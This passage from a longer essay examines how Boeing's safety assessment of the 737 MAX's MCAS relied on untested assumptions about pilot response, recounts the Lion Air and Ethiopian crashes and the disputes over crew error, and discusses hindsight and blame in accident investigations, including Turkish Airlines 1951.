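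If safety analysts don't assume that the pilots will recover, they have to allow for the aircraft hitting the ground. The failure is then classed as "catastrophic", which means its probability should be no more than 1 in a billion, and the same sensor fails 10,000 times too often to meet that target. Even a much more reliable sensor would not be enough, because a single failure could still destroy the aircraft.

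The engineers could add a second sensor and have the software switch itself off when the two disagree. A false command would then require both to fail in the same way. If the failures are independent and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening in a given hour, the chance of both happening in that hour is 1 in 10 billion, which is well within the target. But they may not be independent. On Air France 447, ice blocked more than one speed probe at once.

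The same figures show how reliable pilots must be in the single-sensor design. If crews fail to recover from one in every 100 false readings, the aircraft crashes once in 10 million flight hours, 100 times the rate allowed for a catastrophic failure. To meet the allowed rate of one in a billion flight hours, crews must recover from 9,999 of every 10,000 false readings. The "major" grade depends on this level of reliability, but nobody had to state the number to assign the grade.

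Nobody had a good way to check such a number either. In a 2002 study cited by the NTSB, the FAA and industry found no methods for evaluating the probability of human error with a particular design, and they described the existing qualitative methods as not "very satisfactory".

Engineers rely on pilots to deal with some failures, because an aircraft that had to survive every failure without its crew's help would be very hard to build. FAA guidance lets manufacturers assume that pilots will respond appropriately. One condition is that manufacturers show they have designed the controls and warnings to minimise crew errors. The NTSB objected that Boeing had not examined whether pilots would respond correctly in the conditions the failure would create, not that it had relied on pilots at all.

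### What the simulator tests left out

Boeing tested the hazard with pilots in an engineering simulator, moving the stabiliser at the same speed and for as long as MCAS would have. The pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavier and saw the nose drop.

A false angle-of-attack reading would have caused much more than this. The aircraft's computers use the angle of attack to warn of a stall and correct the speed and altitude readings, so one bad sensor can affect all of them. On all three flights where MCAS later misfired, the stick shaker was vibrating the captain's control column to warn of a stall. The crew also saw two messages, IAS DISAGREE and ALT DISAGREE, which meant that the speeds and altitudes on the left and right displays did not match.

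The simulator tests included none of this. Boeing told the NTSB that it was testing how pilots responded to unintended MCAS operation, whatever the cause, so it did not simulate a faulty sensor. The safety assessment that the NTSB reviewed also omitted the additional alerts. The tests showed that pilots could deal with a moving stabiliser when it was the only thing wrong, but not whether they could recognise it among several other warnings, some of which called for different checklists.

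A direct warning about the sensors might have helped, but many 737 MAX aircraft, including the two that crashed, did not have one. According to the inspector general, Boeing discovered in August 2017 that the warning was missing and never formally notified the FAA or its customers, although it included the information in revised certification documents that October.

The NTSB compared these cockpits with that of Air France 447, where a series of fault messages also did not lead the crew to the cause. After that accident, the BEA recommended that the European regulator study a dedicated warning for such cases. The NTSB's report lists the regulator's response as "partially adequate" and the recommendation as closed in February 2019.

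### Four seconds

The only time limit in the four assumptions is the word "immediate". A figure of about four seconds comes from FAA guidance for test pilots, who must wait before correcting a flight control failure they are testing, to allow for the time an ordinary pilot would need. The guidance allows at least one second to recognise the failure, then one to three seconds to react, depending on the phase of flight.

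After the crashes, an international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, found that manufacturers seemed to have turned this guidance into a design assumption that pilots would respond correctly within four seconds. The panel identified no studies that supported the times. It noted that a test pilot knows which failure is coming and what to do about it, while an airline pilot on a routine flight expects nothing to go wrong. GAMA, a manufacturers' trade association, summarises the panel's findings in *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023).

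Evidence against the figure existed well before the crashes. Several FAA studies had found that general aviation pilots could take many seconds, and sometimes many minutes, to recognise a malfunction and respond. A 2013 NASA study led by Stephen Casner found that airline pilots also took substantially longer than the guidance allowed, even when they expected the event.

Boeing also had a warning from its own simulator. The House Transportation Committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to unintended MCAS operation in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. One slow response doesn't show how pilots in general would behave, but the test pilot had more reason than an airline pilot to expect the failure, and Boeing should have run more tests.

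### The three flights

On the flight before the first accident, a Lion Air crew took off in a 737 MAX whose left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. The captain's stick shaker started as the nose lifted off the runway and continued for the whole flight. Once the flaps were up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds, more than twice the four seconds that manufacturers seemed to allow for pilots to respond correctly. The crew countered it with the trim switches, and this happened several times before they noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself nose-down. The captain turned off the trim motor with the cutout switches, turned it back on, saw the problem return almost at once, and switched it off for good. The crew flew on with manual trim and landed safely.

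The next day, 29 October 2018, a different crew flew the same aircraft out of Jakarta as Lion Air flight 610. The sensors still disagreed by about 20 degrees. The stick shaker started at take-off again, and the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, and later its speed. After the flaps came up, MCAS pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again.

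The crew then extended the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS from operating. When they retracted the flaps, MCAS started again and pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The pilots countered every command, but they only partly countered the last few. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

The FAA first responded by relying on pilots again. On 7 November it ordered changes to the flight manual, describing what a false angle-of-attack reading could do and telling crews to use the cutout switches and leave them off for the rest of the flight. In a risk analysis later that month, the FAA estimated that there would be 2.68 deaths per million flight hours, about 27 times the limit it considered acceptable, and that without new software there could be about 15 crashes over the life of the fleet. The Congressional Research Service reports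 that the FAA nonetheless expected the new procedure to contain the risk until July 2019.

Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed on March 10. Shortly after it left Addis Ababa, the left sensor reading jumped to 74.5 degrees, 59 degrees higher than the right. The stick shaker began, and the speed and altitude displays disagreed. After the flaps came up, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine seconds. About three seconds later, the captain partly countered the movement with the trim switches. MCAS acted again five seconds after that. He fully countered the second movement, but the aircraft was still trimmed too far nose-down.

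The pilots discussed the cutout switches and appear to have used them, as the new procedure required. They still had to pull hard on their columns to stay level. About 32 seconds before the recording ended, electric trim was used twice, briefly, which suggests that someone had turned the motor back on. Five seconds later MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the aircraft crashed near Ejere. All 157 people on board died.

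The pilots did some of what Boeing had expected. All three crews trimmed against the stabiliser's movement, and they may have pulled back on the column before that. But each crew began trimming only after the stabiliser had been moving for nine or ten seconds, and none went straight to the runaway stabiliser procedure. Boeing had expected crews to recognise that failure from continuous movement, but this movement stopped when they trimmed, then started again five seconds later. With the stick shaker going and two sets of instruments disagreeing, the pilots may not have recognised it as the failure in the manual.

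The NTSB found that the three crews responded differently from one another and that none, including the crew that survived, responded as Boeing's safety assessment had assumed. Three flights are a small sample, but this is good evidence that the assumption was wrong.

The pilots who died may still have made mistakes. The earlier Lion Air crew showed that the procedure could work, and the Ethiopian crew had been warned about the failure. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt said in a statement issued with the agency's recommendations that the crews "did not react in the ways Boeing and the FAA assumed they ...". He added that the report did not analyse the pilots' actions. Others did analyse them, and some blamed the crews.

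### What the United States has changed since

In September 2019 the NTSB sent the FAA seven recommendations. It wanted Boeing and the makers of all other US-certified airliners to revisit any safety assessment that assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It wanted them to consider every alert the crew might face, then change the design, procedures or training where necessary. The NTSB also asked the FAA to tell foreign regulators about the problem.

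For future aircraft, the NTSB asked the FAA to develop proper methods for testing assumptions about pilots and to write them into the certification rules. It also asked for design standards for cockpit systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action when several alerts go off together, and for a requirement to install such systems. Sumwalt (2019) told the Senate in *Aviation Safety and the Future of Boeing's 737 MAX* that the process used to approve MCAS still applied to current and future designs.

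Boeing changed MCAS so that it compares the two sensors and stops working if they disagree, and so that it no longer repeats its command while a high reading persists. The FAA cleared the aircraft to return to service in November 2020, with simulator training for pilots. The redesign removes much of the work that the original assessment had left to the crew.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. One section, now in Title 49 of the U.S. Code, forbids the FAA to certify a new or modified airliner unless the applicant has used "realistic assumptions" about how long pilots take to respond. The applicant must base those assumptions on test data, analysis or another technical method, and take account of the scientific consensus among experts in human factors, the study of how people work with machines.

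The ban would answer much of the NTSB's criticism if it were in force, but it begins only on the day after the FAA issues certain other regulations. Those regulations are supposed to follow from an expert review of assumptions about pilots, and the Act requires only the ones that the FAA considers necessary for safety. Abbott (2021) reported in *FAA Human Factors and Systems Safety Activities* that the agency was just starting to review the literature on how quickly pilots respond to alerts. As far as the public record shows, the FAA has not issued the regulations since, so the ban has not taken effect. The only final rule on the FAA's *Recently Published Rulemaking Documents* (2026), a list updated in mid-September, concerned cockpit voice recorders.

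A separate provision on cockpit alerts has more force. Since 27 December 2022, the FAA has been unable to certify a new type of airliner unless its alerting system distinguishes warnings from less urgent messages and helps the crew decide what to do first. Types whose manufacturers applied for certification before 27 December 2020 are exempt. Congress made a special rule for the 737 MAX. Starting one year after the FAA certifies the largest version, the 737-10, newly built MAX aircraft must have safety enhancements approved by the FAA. Starting three years after that certification, every MAX in operation must have them. Notes to the U.S. Code require Boeing, as holder of the type certificate, to pay for the enhancements.

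The FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), which revised its general rules on safety assessments, deals mainly with hidden failures and with inconsistent standards for different systems. It lists four NTSB recommendations that it addresses, none of them from the 737 MAX report. But in one of the four, from 2014, the NTSB asked the FAA to make sure that manufacturers identify and justify the assumptions in their assessments of new technology. New guidance published with the rule covers this, so an applicant should find it harder to leave an assumption about pilots unexamined.

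Reform of the rules for modified aircraft, such as the 737 MAX, has produced only recommendations. The FAA's *Changed Product Rule Aviation Rulemaking Committee Final Report* (2024) proposed that manufacturers consider effects on pilots when they work out which parts of an aircraft a change affects. The committee was still adding to its advice in July 2026.

The industry has begun to write the missing methods itself. In 2023 GAMA acknowledged that no guidance explained how to check the assumptions about pilots in a hazard assessment, and recommended that manufacturers develop a way to demonstrate realistic response times. It has since published work on predicting crew errors, and its *Role & Selection of Pilots for Scenario-Based Human Factors Evaluation & Tests* (2025) covers which pilots should take part in tests. Manufacturers know their cockpits best, but they save money when an assessment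 rates a failure as less severe, so regulators would need to check the methods before relying on them.

Better alerts may take longer still. In October 2024 the FAA's human factors advisers said evidence was urgently needed on how to design systems that guide a crew's response to failures, and they expected the research to take several years. The agency's main proposal for airliner certification in 2026 aims instead to cut the cost and time of certification by reducing the need for exemptions and special conditions. The FAA called the proposal "deregulatory and relieving" and expects it to do this without lowering safety.

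## The dispute over the 737 MAX crews

On 6 November 2018, eight days after the Lion Air crash, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings. Without mentioning MCAS, Boeing warned that such a reading could make the aircraft repeatedly trim itself nose-down, and directed pilots to "existing procedures" for a runaway stabiliser.

Congressional staff later treated this as the start of an effort to blame the crews. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, discusses it under the heading "The Pilot Response Blame Game". The staff accepted that pilots' actions contribute to many accidents, but concluded that Boeing and the FAA had exaggerated the pilots' part in the Lion Air crash and played down the design flaws.

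### What pilots knew about MCAS

Most 737 MAX pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing had asked to leave it out of the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed in March 2016. The FAA also deleted the name from a draft of the emergency order it issued the day after Boeing's bulletin. The FAA's administrator, Stephen Dickson, later explained that a name missing from pilots' documents might have confused them in an emergency, when recognising a runaway stabiliser mattered more.

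Dickson had a point, since the same two cutout switches deal with both an MCAS failure and an ordinary runaway stabiliser. But Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that a pilot has to recognise the problem first. She argued that the signs of an MCAS failure differed a good deal from those of an ordinary runaway stabiliser, and that the order gave only a long list of possible symptoms.

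Boeing had relied on pilots as the backup for MCAS without telling them about it. It described the system to airlines on 10 November, after many of them had asked. On 27 November, Boeing officials met the Allied Pilots Association, the union for American Airlines pilots. One Boeing official rejected the charge that a single fault could defeat MCAS, because the "function and trained pilot are part of the system". A union official answered that the Lion Air pilots "didn't even know the damn system was on the airplane".

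Some people at Boeing had seen the danger. In June 2016 an engineer asked whether a test pilot's trouble with repeated MCAS commands was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, unless a pilot fought MCAS and gradually ended up in "a large mistrim", which is what happened to the Lion Air crew. Boeing noted its test pilot's ten-second response in at least six internal documents, but the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that Boeing had told the FAA.

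In the November 2018 messages that the committee quotes, Boeing presented the failure as something a trained crew already knew how to handle, which implied, without stating, that the Lion Air crew had made a mistake. After the second crash, in an April 2019 *Inc.* magazine article that the committee cites, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, explicitly put part of the blame on pilots for not "completely" following procedures. The pilots' union called this "inexcusable".

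### The case for pilot error

Politicians and commentators went further than Boeing. At a House hearing in 2019, Sam Graves, the senior Republican on the transportation committee, said that pilots trained in the United States would have handled both emergencies. In *Was pilot error a factor in the Boeing 737 Max crashes?*, Gates traced Graves's main points to a paper by two American pilots, Vaughn Cordle and Don McGregor. Institutional investors with large holdings in Boeing stock had paid for the paper.

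The funding is a reason to check the paper's claims but doesn't refute them. The authors also took positions that were awkward for Boeing. They called its failure to explain MCAS the second-largest factor in the Lion Air crash, and told Gates that pilots needed simulator training before the MAX flew again, when Boeing was proposing two hours of training on an iPad.

Cordle and McGregor (2019) argued in *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes* that pilot error was the most important factor in both accidents. Their case is strongest for the Ethiopian flight, whose crew had the benefit of everything Boeing and the FAA had sent out after the Lion Air crash.

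The case against the crew begins with speed. The engines stayed at 94 per cent, a normal setting for climbing, for the whole flight. The aircraft reached about 380 knots, 40 above its certified limit, while an overspeed alarm sounded. At that speed the air presses so hard on the tail that pilots can barely turn the hand wheel that trims the stabiliser. If the crew had pulled back the throttles, they might have been able to turn it. If they had also slowed enough to extend the flaps, MCAS would have stopped.

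After using the cutout switches, the crew kept climbing for a few minutes by pulling hard on their control columns. They then departed from the procedure by restoring power to the electric trim, and so to MCAS. They trimmed only briefly, although holding the trim switches would have countered the nose-down command. Cordle and McGregor estimated that the crew lost control within 18 seconds of restoring the power.

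The authors also pointed to the first officer's 361 flying hours, when most major US airlines wanted at least 1,000 to 1,500 hours in jets before hiring a pilot. They suspected that he had turned the trim wheel the wrong way. Their evidence was a very small nose-down movement of the stabiliser while the motor was off, and the French investigators did not include the suspicion in their own criticisms of the crew.

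The paper also appears to be wrong about Boeing's bulletin. Cordle and McGregor wrote that the bulletin had highlighted that extending the flaps disables MCAS, but Ethiopia's investigators found that it did not mention the flaps at all, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). The crew can hardly have been careless in not using a remedy that Boeing had left out.

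Cordle and McGregor argued that the pilots on the Lion Air accident flight chose the wrong checklist, failed to recognise the runaway stabiliser, and changed who was flying at a critical moment. They compared these pilots with the crew who had saved the same aircraft the day before. But on that earlier flight, a third pilot in the spare cockpit seat had suggested using the cutout switches. Cordle and McGregor took this as a sign that not all Lion Air pilots knew how to deal with a runaway stabiliser. It is also evidence that an ordinary crew of two might not have found the answer in time. The earlier captain also did not record the runaway trim or the use of the switches, so the next crew lacked the most useful information anyone had about the aircraft.

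The Lion Air pilots therefore fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone better than the Ethiopian pilots do. Boeing had told them nothing about MCAS, and even Cordle and McGregor conceded that knowing about it might have changed the outcome. The Ethiopian pilots had instructions, and it is harder to judge whether those were enough.

### Two simulator sessions

Ethiopia's transport minister, Dagmawit Moges, said in April 2019 that the crew had repeatedly performed "all the procedures" the manufacturer provided (DW, *First Ethiopia crash report*, 2019). Her account was too generous, since the crew had turned the electric trim back on.

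Pilots soon tested the claim that a better crew would have coped. Gates describes a simulator session, first reported in *Aviation Week*, in which a US-based MAX crew started from the point where the Ethiopian pilots used the cutout switches. They flew at 250 knots, about 100 knots slower than the real aircraft, and still could not turn the trim wheel.

The crew saved the simulated aircraft with an old technique called the "roller coaster". A pilot releases the control column to take some load off the tail, cranks the trim wheel while it will move, pulls up, and repeats. The technique had not appeared in US pilot manuals for decades. The crew lost 8,000 feet using it, more height than the Ethiopian aircraft ever had. In a second session, a European 737 instructor pulled on the column with all his strength while his co-pilot struggled to turn the trim wheel, which would not move.

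Two sessions are a small sample, but they count heavily against Graves, because the pilots in the first were trained in the United States, knew what was coming, and were flying more slowly. The result also weakens the argument about speed, since the wheel jammed even at 250 knots. High speed made matters worse, but once the crew had cut the power with the stabiliser so far nose-down, they would have been in serious trouble even at a lower speed.

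McGregor conceded that any pilot in that position would have had great difficulty recovering. But he objected that the sessions began at "the most difficult part" of the flight, and argued that the crew should have stopped the sequence earlier. The objection is fair, because sessions that tested only recovery could not show whether a better crew would have avoided the situation.

The other replies concerned what a manufacturer may expect of pilots. Bjorn Fehrm, a Swedish pilot and aerospace engineer, told Gates that an aircraft has to be safe for all of the world's roughly 300,000 airline pilots, not only for a very proficient one on a good day. The European instructor had known poor captains with 30,000 flight hours and very good first officers with 300 or 400. Chesley Sullenberger, who landed an airliner on the Hudson River in 2009, testified to the House that the startle of a sudden emergency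 "is real and it is huge". A former senior Boeing executive agreed that some overseas pilots had less experience than Americans but declined to blame the two crews, saying, "We put the pilots into a bad situation."

### Indonesia's nine factors

Indonesia's transport safety committee, the KNKT, published its final report on the Lion Air crash in October 2019. The report defined a contributing factor as an action, omission or condition that helped bring about the accident (as reprinted by World of Aviation). It listed nine such factors, without ranking them.

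The factors in the Lion Air crash included the aircraft, the airline and the crew. According to Bellamy (2019), the KNKT criticised Lion Air's record keeping, which could have exposed the fault earlier. A repair company had supplied the replacement angle-of-attack sensor with an error of 21 degrees. DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019) lists the aircraft's design and the lack of proper pilot training among the major contributors.

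The KNKT also faulted the pilots. Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610* quotes its finding that they had trouble with manual flying, carrying out checklists and communicating. The same weaknesses had appeared in their training. An investigator, Nurcahyo Utomo, said that the crash would not have happened if any one of the nine factors had been missing.

Listing the factors necessary to a crash is a good way to include the crew in the explanation without treating them as the only cause, but it doesn't show which factors mattered most or who should have dealt with them. A pilot's slow checklist and a design that let one sensor push the nose down can both be necessary to a crash, even though the company had years to reconsider its design and the pilots had only minutes to respond.

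### Ethiopia's report and its critics

The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau (EAIB) released its final report on 23 December 2022. It gives the probable cause as "repetitive and uncommanded airplane-nose-down inputs from the MCAS", as quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*. All ten contributing factors concern MCAS or Boeing's assumptions about pilots. The head of the investigation, Amdeye Ayalew, blamed Boeing for failing to disclose problems with MCAS, according to Africanews' *Ethiopia state investigators releases final report on deadly 2019 Boeing 737* (2022).

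The NTSB and the BEA had both taken part in the investigation, and both agreed with the EAIB about MCAS. They objected to what it had left out. Each published its own comments, which the NTSB (2022) called an "unusual step", because the EAIB had not included them in its report. The main disagreements were these:

| Question | EAIB | NTSB and BEA |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the sensor fail? | Probably a production defect | Almost certainly a bird strike |
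| Did the warnings of conflicting speeds and altitudes appear? | No | Yes, though the BEA thinks the crew probably never saw them |
| Why did the crew not follow procedures? | Alarms and stress overwhelmed them | Training, experience and teamwork also need examining |
| What else contributed? | Only factors linked to MCAS | The crew's actions and the airline's training as well |

The evidence about the sensor favours critics of the Ethiopian report. WTOP's *US officials criticize Ethiopian report on Boeing Max crash* (2022) reports that Ethiopian officials said they had found no sign of a bird strike. But the NTSB noted that they had not searched the ground beneath the point where the sensor failed. The sensor's maker had concluded from wind tunnel tests and modelling that only an impact could explain the data. The maker had an interest in ruling out a defect, but the NTSB and the BEA accepted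 its finding.

The BEA's comments, which appear in full in *Accident du Boeing 737 immatriculé ET-AVJ et exploité par Ethiopian Airlines*, are mostly about the period before MCAS activated. Pilots are supposed to respond to the stick shaker from memory by disconnecting the autopilot and the autothrottle, which sets engine power. The captain instead tried three times to engage the autopilot, first at about 350 feet, although the airline's policy was to wait until 500 feet.

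The third attempt to engage the autopilot worked. Because of false data from the broken sensor, the autopilot calculated a minimum safe speed above the aircraft's maximum speed and lowered the nose to reach it. The autopilot disconnected after 33 seconds. The sensor fault had also kept the autothrottle at take-off power, and neither pilot reduced the power.

The BEA also criticised the captain's use of the electric trim. When MCAS first acted, he pulled on the column with at least 100 pounds of force but trimmed for only two seconds. He never trimmed enough afterwards to correct this, so the stabiliser was still far out of position when the crew cut power to the electric trim. In later simulator sessions, pilots found it instinctive to keep trimming until the column felt light.

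This supports McGregor's claim that the crew had chances to recover before the point where the re-enactments began. It also complicates his complaint about thrust, because although the crew should have noticed their speed, a faulty sensor had left the engines at high power and made the autopilot dive to gain speed. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB and FAA investigator who harshly criticized the EAIB's report, still called that "a design issue".

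The EAIB gave some attention to the pilots. According to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*, it argued that a very unusual emergency can cause "a total loss of understanding", and that the stick shaker had badly disrupted the crew's teamwork. This explanation is plausible and close to what the BEA had said of the Air France pilots. But the EAIB did not ask why these two pilots were so poorly prepared for a failure that had destroyed a similar aircraft four months earlier.

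The airline may have contributed to the crew's mistakes. Ethiopian Airlines sent Boeing's instructions to pilots through Logipad, a tablet application. The BEA objected that this gave the airline no way to check that crews had read and understood them. The NTSB wanted the report to examine how well airlines teach the link between airspeed and the force needed to trim by hand, which the crew needed to know. An investigation that leaves out the pilots' mistakes is unlikely to produce recommendations on either subject.

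Leaving the crew out of an explanation can therefore distort it, just as blaming them can, and may even be unfair to the pilots. The BEA thought that the first officer was overwhelmed from the moment the stick shaker started, and complained that the EAIB had cut the parts of the cockpit transcript that showed him struggling. Those passages would have made his mistakes plainer, but they would also have strengthened the case that the airline had put an inexperienced pilot in a position he could not manage.

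The NTSB went further than the BEA in one respect, telling the EAIB that proper management of the emergency "would have allowed the crew to recover the airplane". That claim is compatible with the NTSB's 2019 criticism of Boeing's assumptions about pilots, because a recovery can be possible for a crew that does everything right and still be far too unlikely for engineers to rely on.

### Whose investigation

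Every investigator in this dispute works for a government, and some of those governments had a stake in the answer. The Ethiopian government owns Ethiopian Airlines, and the EAIB investigated a crash involving that airline, its pilots and the country's main airport. The errors the NTSB found in the EAIB's report all tended to shift blame away from the airline, pilots and airport and towards Boeing. The EAIB's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report B737- MAX 8, ET-AVJ* (2022) includes the standard international statement that an investigation is not meant "to apportion blame or liability", but this does not guarantee neutrality.

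The United States had interests too, since Boeing is one of its largest exporters. The day before the report came out, the US Export-Import Bank completed $281 million in loan guarantees to help Ethiopian Airlines buy more MAX aircraft. Guzzetti acknowledged that the NTSB is "somewhat compelled" to consider an American manufacturer's views, though he thought the agency had based its conclusions on facts.

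Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology whose sister died on the Ethiopian flight, told the reporter he worried that the American and French comments would leave people remembering only a bird and some pilots who "just didn't know what they were doing". This does not seem to have happened. Guzzetti said the public had "hammered" Boeing, and he thought Boeing deserved it. The MAX's defect, like the Therac-25's, was so glaring that most of the blame went to the manufacturer, at least after a second aircraft had crashed.

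By then Boeing had also accepted sole liability for the Ethiopian crash in a 2021 civil settlement, and it admitted full responsibility in open court in 2026, as Finn (2026) reported in *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash*. Neither admission shows what the crew did or why.

The BEA is the hardest critic to dismiss. It is a French agency, and France is the home of Airbus, Boeing's main rival, so it is unlikely to have made its comments to protect Boeing. Ethiopia had chosen the BEA to read the flight recorders because it wanted an analysis independent of the United States.

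## How accident investigations arrive at pilot error

The investigators who disagreed about the 737 MAX crews all worked under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation. The annex states that the sole objective of an accident investigation is to prevent accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. It defines causes as the actions, omissions, events or conditions that led to an accident, and adds that identifying them does not imply fault. Critics have long argued that investigators place the blame on operators anyway.

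When investigators name something a person did as a cause, the finding sounds like an accusation. Assigning fault is not the job of Canada's Transportation Safety Board, but the statute quoted in Johnson and Holloway's *'Systemic Failures' and 'Human Error' in Canadian TSB Aviation Reports* forbids the Board to withhold a finding "merely because fault or liability might be inferred" from it.

Journalists often infer blame from a finding about what the operator did. In June 2026 a Tesla crashed into a house in Katy, Texas, killing a 76-year-old woman. The driver told police that the self-driving software was on. Condon (2026), in *Fed probe suggests Tesla's self-driving feature wasn't to blame in crash*, reported the NTSB's finding that the driver had overridden the software by pressing the accelerator to full speed. A Florida television station published the same AP story on its website under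 a summary stating that investigators considered the driver "to blame". He may well be to blame, but the pedal's position doesn't show why he pressed it.

### From the recorders to a cause

Investigators begin with whatever evidence survives. Flight recorders store control movements and voices to the second, but they don't show whether engineers decided years earlier that a fault was tolerable. To find that out, investigators need the manufacturer's files and staff. Even cockpit data can be incomplete. The recorded data from Air France 447 included the pilots' stick movements but not the flight director's commands, which the BEA had to reconstruct.

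Someone who studies only accidents also misses the flights on which the crew saved the aircraft. Researchers working for the FAA found from normal flight data that pilots regularly deal with system failures and malfunctions.

Investigators then arrange the events in a sequence, which has to start somewhere. Sidney Dekker, a human factors specialist who also flew the 737 part-time, calls any starting point arbitrary in his study of a crash at Amsterdam, *Report of the Flight Crew Human Factors Investigation* (2009). He began his own sequence with a warning horn in the cockpit about ten minutes before impact. If he had begun with the manufacturer's review of the same fault five years earlier, the first people in the sequence would have been engineers.

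Investigators must also decide how far back to trace the causes, since every cause has causes of its own. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen argued in 1990 that analysts tend to stop when the evidence runs out, or when they reach a familiar explanation or something they know how to fix. A dead pilot's mistake can meet all three conditions. Stopping near the cockpit can also be justified because, as Dekker acknowledges, the further an action is from the accident in time and place, the harder it is to connect to what the crew did. Even when investigators can show that a pilot pulled back on the stick, they can rarely show that a better manual would have stopped him.

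Finally, investigators have to word the conclusion. The NTSB separates the probable cause from contributing factors. Readers naturally take the probable cause as the answer and quote it, even though the findings on contributing factors may also be correct. Holloway and Johnson, in *On the Prevalence of Organizational Factors in Recent U.S. Transportation Accidents*, quote the NTSB's conclusion on a 2002 bus crash in New York State. The probable cause was that the driver fell asleep because of his "deliberate failure" to rest, and the bus company's poor oversight of its drivers was a contributing factor.

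### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight affects all these decisions. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave groups of students the same passage about a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and asked how likely each of four outcomes had been. Students who weren't told the result gave a British victory a probability of 34 per cent on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57 per cent. Students told that the Gurkhas had won gave that outcome 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among those who weren't told the result.

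Expertise may not do much to stop knowledge of the outcome from affecting judgment. In 1991 Robert Caplan and colleagues asked 112 anaesthetists to rate the care in cases where patients had been harmed. When the researchers changed an injury from temporary to permanent and nothing else, the share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points. Neither experiment tested accident investigators. Investigators have months to correct a first impression, but they also know the outcome before they start.

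In accident reports, hindsight tends to appear as a claim that the crew should have noticed something. Dekker distinguishes information that was physically available in the cockpit from information a crew could realistically have observed, given the displays and everything else they were doing. After a crash, it's easy to pick out the one reading that mattered from the many that were available to the crew.

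### Turkish Airlines 1951

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines Boeing 737-800 from Istanbul was approaching Amsterdam with 128 passengers. The first officer, a former air force pilot who was new to the 737, was flying. The captain, who had almost 11,000 hours on the 737, was instructing him, and a third pilot was there to catch anything they missed.

The aircraft had two radio altimeters, which measure height above the ground. The left one wrongly showed −8 feet, and the crew knew it was malfunctioning. They were using the right-hand autopilot, which took its height from the right altimeter, so they had reason to think the fault didn't matter. But the autothrottle used the left altimeter unless the system detected an error in it, and the system detected none. Pilots could not have learned this from Boeing's manuals or training.

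Air traffic control had kept the aircraft at 2,000 feet and turned it towards the runway when it was already close. The aircraft therefore had to descend to the glide path from above while slowing down, which requires idle engines. The pilots expected the autothrottle to cut the thrust, and it did, but it had entered a mode meant for the last 27 feet before landing. The display showed "RETARD", as it does in an ordinary descent.

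For 70 seconds the aircraft behaved as the crew wanted. Then it slowed below the selected 144 knots and the autothrottle didn't add power, while the autopilot kept raising the nose to stay on the glide path. The pilots, who were finishing the landing checklist, had to notice that something had failed to happen, which Dekker says research has shown to be very difficult. There were also visible signs, including a nose that was much too high and a frame around the speed reading that began to flash at 126 knots.

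The stick shaker went off at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the thrust levers forward, but the captain took over, probably interrupting him, and the autothrottle pulled the levers back to idle. The levers went fully forward nine seconds after the warning began. By then the aircraft had stalled, with about 350 feet left. It crashed in a field 1.5 kilometres from the runway, killing nine people, including all three pilots.

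The Dutch Safety Board's official report, *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol Airport, 25 February 2009* (2010), attributes the accident to a "convergence of circumstances". The Board found that the crew could not have known the autothrottle was using the false height. It also found that they should have abandoned the approach at 1,000 feet because the checklist was unfinished, that they failed to monitor their speed, and that they did not carry out the stall recovery correctly. A prompt and correct recovery would have saved the aircraft.

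The Board also criticised Boeing. In 2004 the company had reviewed two incidents in which the same false reading triggered the same mode. It decided this was not a safety problem, partly because it expected pilots to have enough warning to step in. Boeing later made much the same assumption about MCAS. The Board thought Boeing could reasonably have recognised the danger and should have told pilots about it in 2004.

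But at the press conference announcing the Board's conclusions, its chairman said, "The pilots could have prevented this," according to The New York Times.

### The draft and the missing study

The Board had commissioned Dekker's study, which he finished in July 2009. He acknowledged that the pilots had made fatal mistakes, but disputed that they had rushed the approach, since they had prepared early and had only the final flap setting and the checklist left. The training at Turkish Airlines appeared to match industry standards. Dekker argued that if that training and the captain's experience were not enough, few other airlines could feel safe. After the crash, Boeing advised pilots to watch the automation more closely. Dekker objected that one faulty sensor could still cut the power.

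In January 2020, The New York Times reported that the Board had dropped plans to publish the study. Dekker estimated that about one page's worth of his 129 pages had reached the final report. The newspaper also described how the report had changed after an American team, led by the NTSB and including Boeing and the FAA, commented on the draft.

A software fix available since 2006 made the autothrottle compare the readings of both altimeters, but Boeing offered no version of it for some older aircraft. The draft had called this "remarkable". The Americans replied that no unacceptable risk had been identified, and the Board deleted the sentence and inserted their description of Boeing's safety programme. After the Americans complained that the draft had not properly emphasised some of the pilots' errors, the Board also added that the captain could have used the situation to teach the first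 officer a "lesson" about following procedure.

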